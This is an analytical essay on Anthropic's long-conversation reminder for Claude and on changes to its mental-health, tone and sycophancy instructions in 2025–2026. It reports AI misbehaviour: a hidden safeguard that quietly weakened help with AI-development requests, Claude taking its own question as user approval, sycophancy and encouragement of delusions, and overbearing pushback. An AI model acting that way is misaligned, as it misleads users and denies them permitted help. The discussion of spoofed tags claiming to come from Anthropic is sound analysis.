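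An opt-out is harder to reconcile with the reminder's purpose. The passage on psychosis is about people who may be ill "unknowingly", and someone who believes a chatbot has confirmed a great discovery has an obvious motive to switch off the criticism. Anthropic's later finding that users gave favourable ratings to conversations that may have distorted their beliefs supports this concern. An opt-out from the rules on praise and emojis would carry less risk, although the ban on flattery protects some users from encouragement they would be better off without.

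In 2026, Anthropic tried an invisible safeguard in a different area, and users objected to that too. According to Willison, the company had made its model Claude Fable 5 less effective at requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. After an outcry in June, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas the company could target a hidden one more narrowly and cause few false positives. Anthropic said this had been the wrong trade-off and that users should be able to see its safeguards and the reasons for them.

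The two cases differ because Anthropic used the Fable 5 safeguard to deliberately give some users worse help. But the comparison still suggests that hiding the reminder, as Fitzgerald proposed, would have angered people once they found out.

Anthropic's handling of the reminder in 2025 had the drawbacks of both approaches. Users found the orders in Claude's reasoning without any explanation. The same sentences were already public in the Opus 4.1 system prompt, so publishing the reminder would have revealed only that Anthropic was repeating them. It would also have let users check that the company was not sending something worse.

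The complaint about secrecy is therefore the stronger of the two, and it still partly applies. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) praised Anthropic for publishing its prompts and their history, but found that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that were missing from the published version. Willison concluded that crucial portions remained unpublished, but the evidence is the model's own account of its instructions, which may be inaccurate in its details.

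### Putting Anthropic's words into the user's message

Codependent AI's objection that Claude cannot tell the reminder from the user's own words has a technical basis. A chat reaches a language model as one continuous text, in which special markers show where each speaker's words begin and end. *Edward James Young's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Qwen 3, a Chinese model with separate markers for the operator's instructions, the user and the assistant. Without these markers, the model would have no indication that it was reading a conversation and might continue the user's side of it.

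The reminder appeared inside the user's turn, and its tag name, "long_conversation_reminder", did not identify an author. A model could get the author wrong, though it could reasonably infer that a company had written the reminder, because users seldom end a question with eight paragraphs of rules for Claude.

Such a mistake could lead Claude to conclude that the user had asked for blunt criticism, and to supply more of it than the person wanted. Claude could also treat the words about mania and psychosis as something the user had brought up, and so as a sign of the trouble it was supposed to watch for. The second possibility is speculative, but it would be an especially unfair false alarm because Anthropic would have supplied the evidence.

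Claude does sometimes confuse speakers. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects cases in which Claude gave itself an instruction and then insisted the user had given it. In one case, Claude asked itself whether to save its progress and took its own question as the user's approval. Some reports suggest that this happens most often near the context window limit, and the reminder also appears late in chats.

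Dwyer's cases are an imperfect comparison because Claude had written the words itself, and the main examples come from coding work in 2026 rather than from Claude.ai in 2025. Dwyer also suspects that the software around the model caused the confusion, rather than the model itself. The cases show that confusion about authorship can happen in practice, but not that the reminder caused it.

Anthropic answered in two stages, both recorded in its *System Prompts*. First, in September 2025, it put a notice in Sonnet 4.5's system prompt stating that Anthropic adds the tagged text. This answers the objection directly, but Anthropic itself says Claude may forget the system prompt in a long chat.

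By 19 November, Anthropic had added a warning that users can put text in tags at the end of their own messages and even claim that it comes from Anthropic, so the tags can't prove who wrote the text. Anthropic also told Claude that it would never send a reminder that loosened Claude's restrictions or conflicted with Claude's values, and that Claude should be cautious about tagged text that pushed it toward either. Claude can therefore judge a doubtful passage by its content.

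These notices make the objection much weaker for later models than for Opus 4.1. But better labelling inside the message doesn't address another part of the objection, that Anthropic was adding to messages people regarded as their own. If Claude's chat format allows a separate company message in the middle of a conversation, Anthropic could have put the reminder there and left the user's message unchanged.

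## How Anthropic changed its instructions, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic dates its published system prompts, so readers can trace how its instructions on mental health changed after the first complaints. The prompts don't include the reasons for the changes or the text of the reminder. They show what Claude read at the start of a chat, but offer only indirect evidence of what Anthropic added later in the chat.

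With Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic dropped the long passage on criticising theories but kept the one on mania and psychosis. It rewrote the latter passage within two months.

### A softer passage on mental health

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish-language page with the prompts in English, lists the new version under 24 November 2025. Claude was now supposed to act on signs that someone "is unknowingly experiencing" symptoms, where the earlier wording was "may unknowingly be experiencing". Read literally, the new wording sets a higher bar for acting, but signs of illness in a chat are uncertain under either version, and the change may be too small to affect a model's behavior.

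Anthropic also added a sentence that probably matters more, telling Claude that reasonable disagreements with it "should not be considered detachment from reality". In the 2025 reminder, Anthropic had told Claude both to criticise a user's theory and to watch for detachment from reality. A user who kept rejecting the criticism because they thought Claude was wrong could have seemed increasingly detached.

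Anthropic also removed the order to stay vigilant even when a chat began with "seemingly harmless thinking". It told Claude instead to watch for "any mental health issues that might only become clear" as the chat went on. The new wording casts less suspicion on ordinary ideas, but it covers more kinds of illness, and Claude still had to watch people who had shown no signs of illness.

Anthropic also changed its instructions on tone. It told Sonnet 4.5 to be warm in casual, emotional or advice-driven conversations, and Opus 4.5 to be warm in general and to avoid "negative or condescending assumptions" about users' abilities and judgment. Claude could still push back, but constructively and kindly. Not every change was towards warmth, since Anthropic deleted the instruction to provide emotional support alongside medical information at the same time.

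Some of this text may be slightly older than Opus 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes a line about rude users from that model's prompt and notes that Anthropic added the same line to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on 19 November. Anthropic may have added the new passage on mental health to those two prompts on the same day.

On 18 January 2026, Anthropic reworded its description of the reminder but kept nearly the same meaning. It had previously written that Claude "may forget its instructions", and it now wrote that the reminder "exists to help Claude remember" them. Anthropic also added the reminder to a list of six reminders and warnings that it may send when a classifier detects something in a message or "some other condition has been met". This gives some support to Codependent AI's claim that a classifier can trigger the reminder, though Anthropic does not say which trigger applies to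 which item.

In the same revision, Anthropic told Claude to own its mistakes without "excessive apology". This rule discourages replies like Claude's profuse apology to Mary Vale after the night in September 2025.

### Concern without a diagnosis

The passage on mental health stayed the same in the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. The next large change came on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5, a model in a new tier above Opus. Anthropic now told Claude to avoid "making claims about any individual's mental state", including the user's (*Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5*, 2026). This time Anthropic gave a reason, saying that Claude depends on what the user tells it and cannot verify it.

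Anthropic also told Claude not to name a diagnosis that the person had not disclosed, even conversationally, unless the person raised the label first. This comes close to Vale's complaint about clinical labels. But Anthropic still required Claude to share its concerns openly when it noticed signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality.

Suppose a user writes that they have not slept for four nights and that radio presenters are sending them coded messages. Claude can say that four nights without sleep is worrying, that it does not believe the presenters are sending messages, and that the user should see a doctor soon. It cannot say that this sounds like mania. Claude can therefore usually follow both rules by discussing what the person has described without naming an illness.

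The rules are still in tension. Claude can't decide whether to voice concern without first judging that the person may be ill, which is the kind of claim it is supposed to avoid making to them. That judgment may appear in its visible reasoning, where a user could read the clinical words. In the same prompt, Anthropic says that one of its child-safety rules applies to Claude's reasoning as well as its reply, but it does not say this about the rule on mental states.

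Leaving out the name of an illness also has a drawback. The duty to voice concern is about people who do not know they are ill, so they are unlikely to have disclosed a diagnosis. Some of them might take a warning more seriously, or explain themselves better to a doctor, if they had heard the word "mania". Anthropic gave up that benefit to make false alarms less hurtful, though not rarer. Someone who is well can more easily shrug off being told to rest and see a doctor than being told that they seem psychotic.

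Another new rule is in tension with research on delusional conversations. When Claude raises concerns of this kind, it is to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior". In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues with the invented patient Lee, the safer models often admitted their earlier mistakes. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid long confessions that give the user more to argue about. But if Claude has agreed with someone for a hundred messages and then expresses worry without mentioning its own part, it could seem cold or dishonest.

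Anthropic also told Fable 5 not to foster over-reliance on Claude. It was never to ask a person to keep talking, thank them merely for reaching out, or repeat that it was willing to continue. The original reminder did not mention reliance on Claude. The new instruction also restricts what Claude says instead of telling it to look for symptoms in the user, so a mistake in applying it does not insult anyone. But Claude was also told to maintain "a consistent approach of care" throughout the conversation, and someone who is lonely at three in the morning may hear a suggestion to seek other support as a dismissal if Claude does not also offer to go on talking.

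### Different rules for different models

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the company had removed the paragraph on over-reliance by 1 September, less than three months after Fable 5 came out, but kept the rules on mental states and diagnoses. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) offers two guesses at the reason: at best, the paragraph had led Claude to end conversations too abruptly, and at worst, people had used Claude less. Anthropic has not said whether either is right. It kept a narrower rule that Claude should not ask users to stay once they are ready to leave.

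Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, between the two Fable models. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains neither the ban on claims about mental states nor the paragraph on over-reliance. Claude still may not diagnose anyone under that prompt, but Anthropic did not specify that naming an undisclosed condition counts as a diagnosis.

| System prompt | Voice concern about signs of illness | Reasonable disagreement is not detachment | No claims about users' mental states | No fostering of over-reliance |
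|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 5, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Haiku 4.5, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

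The last two rows come from prompts both dated 9 November 2026, when Fable 5.2 was already Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) still lacks the ban on claims about mental states, while Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes it. Neither prompt establishes what Anthropic told Fable 5.2, because the company evidently writes different rules for different models. Users can switch models mid-chat, which can change Claude's instructions about their mental health.

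Every prompt in the table includes an instruction to voice concern. Anthropic changed how Claude should talk to people it is worried about, but kept asking Claude to notice them.

### What happened to the reminder itself

Some users reported in late 2025 that Anthropic had softened the reminder. The published prompts don't show whether it had. Anthropic still listed the reminder in the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 and said that it helps Claude "keep its instructions over long conversations", but has not published the current text.

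The softer system prompts are weak evidence that Anthropic softened the reminder too. If it had kept the 2025 text, Claude would have started a chat with instructions to avoid condescending assumptions and later received the older warning about "seemingly harmless thinking". If Anthropic wanted Claude to remember its instructions, it would have had good reason to remove this contradiction, for example by having the reminder repeat parts of the current prompt. But if it left the reminder unchanged for Sonnet 4.5, it had already let the two texts differ.

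Anthropic does not seem to have credited the protests with any of these revisions. The sentence on disagreement and the ban on undisclosed diagnoses match users' earlier complaints, but Anthropic could have reached the same rules through its own tests or advice from clinicians.

Anthropic also removed most of the reminder's original subjects from its system prompts. Of the eight passages that users copied in 2025, the Fable 5 prompt keeps recognisable versions of two, on self-destructive behaviour and on signs of psychosis. The rules on emojis and emotes, both in the Opus 4.5 prompt of January 2026, are gone, and the passage on honest feedback has been reduced to a line about Claude's willingness to push back and be honest. The section on wellbeing grew from under 200 words for Sonnet 4.5 to roughly 1,000 for Fable 5, mostly through detailed rules on self-harm, eating disorders and crisis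 services.

### Training Claude to push back

Anthropic can also change Claude's behaviour through training, without adding an instruction near the end of a chat. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes rewarding its models during training for appropriate replies to people in distress. It decides what is appropriate using both people's feedback and its own view of what Claude's character should be.

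The post includes test results for Opus 4.1, the model involved in many of the first complaints, and for the three 4.5 models. Each figure is the percentage of replies or scenarios that Anthropic judged appropriate. Anthropic did not publish a score for every combination.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
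| Longer conversations about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 78% | – | 86% |
| Taking over real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm | 36% | 73% | – | 91% |
| Taking over older chats that may have been sycophantic | – | 16.5% | 37% | 10% |

Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages but fell far behind in longer conversations, which suggests that Anthropic had reason to worry about long chats with that model in particular. The comparison is rough, because the tests of longer conversations also had stricter criteria, such as offering resources without being overbearing.

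For the last two tests, Anthropic took real chats with older versions of Claude and had a newer model continue them from partway through. The newer model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so it has trouble changing direction. Claude faces much the same difficulty after spending twenty-five messages encouraging a weak theory. Opus 4.5 recovered well when the subject was suicide or self-harm, but rarely when the problem was flattery.

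The 10% for Opus 4.5 is less bad than it looks, because Anthropic used a broad set of old chats, not just those in which Claude had gone wrong, and some probably needed no correction. In another test, one Claude model played out worrying scenarios with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, and another model graded the transcripts. All three 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. If Sonnet 4.5 already flattered users much less, that might explain why Anthropic felt able to drop the passage on theories from its prompt.

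Anthropic attributes the gap between Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found in its own testing that this "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". It then reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Users had made much the same complaint about the reminder. Training can make Claude's pushback more consistent and keep users from finding instructions in its visible reasoning, but Anthropic still has to choose how much Claude should disagree with users.

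None of these results measures the effect of the reminder. Anthropic ran the suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt to see the models' underlying tendencies. It does not say whether it included the prompt in the sycophancy tests, and it mentions no test comparing the models with and without the reminder.

Anthropic also continued to use instructions alongside training. In its safety report on Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. Breunig calls such additions "hot fixes", changes to the prompt that correct habits that are hard to train away. They are quick to make, but they do not apply to software that developers build with the API.

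For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic also uses a safeguard that doesn't rely on Claude's judgment. A classifier scans chats on Claude.ai, and when it finds a possible risk, a banner directs the user to a helpline or other human support. The user can see the banner, and it doesn't depend on the length of the chat. The classifier can be wrong, since it also flags fiction about suicide. Anthropic describes no equivalent banner for delusions, which are harder to recognise from a few messages.

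### Bedtime advice, system messages and Reflect

In May 2026, users complained that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep, sometimes while they were working. An Anthropic employee called the habit a "character tic", which suggests it was a quirk of the model rather than the result of a deliberate instruction. The reminder could have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. Another possible cause is the published instruction to care for the person's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation". But Anthropic had used that wording since at least November 2025, so it does not explain why the complaints spread in May.

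Around the same time, Anthropic introduced a feature relevant to the objection that it was putting its words into users' messages. With Claude Opus 4.8, developers using the API could place system messages in the middle of a conversation, separate from the user's text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a beta feature called "turn-scoped system messages", whose name suggests that the instructions apply to a single turn. Such a message could contain a reminder without making it look like part of the user's question.

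Anthropic does not appear to have used this for the reminder on Claude.ai. In the Opus 5 prompt of November 2026, Anthropic still describes the reminder as "appended to the person's message". The company may have practical reasons for keeping the old arrangement, such as supporting older models, but it has not given any.

In July 2026, Anthropic launched Reflect, a dashboard where users can review their habits with Claude. Someone who suspects they spend too many nights talking to a chatbot can check privately, without Claude raising the subject during a conversation. This avoids the false alarms that angered people in 2025. But the dashboard is much less likely to help someone in a delusional spiral, who may look at a month of long conversations and see evidence of important work.
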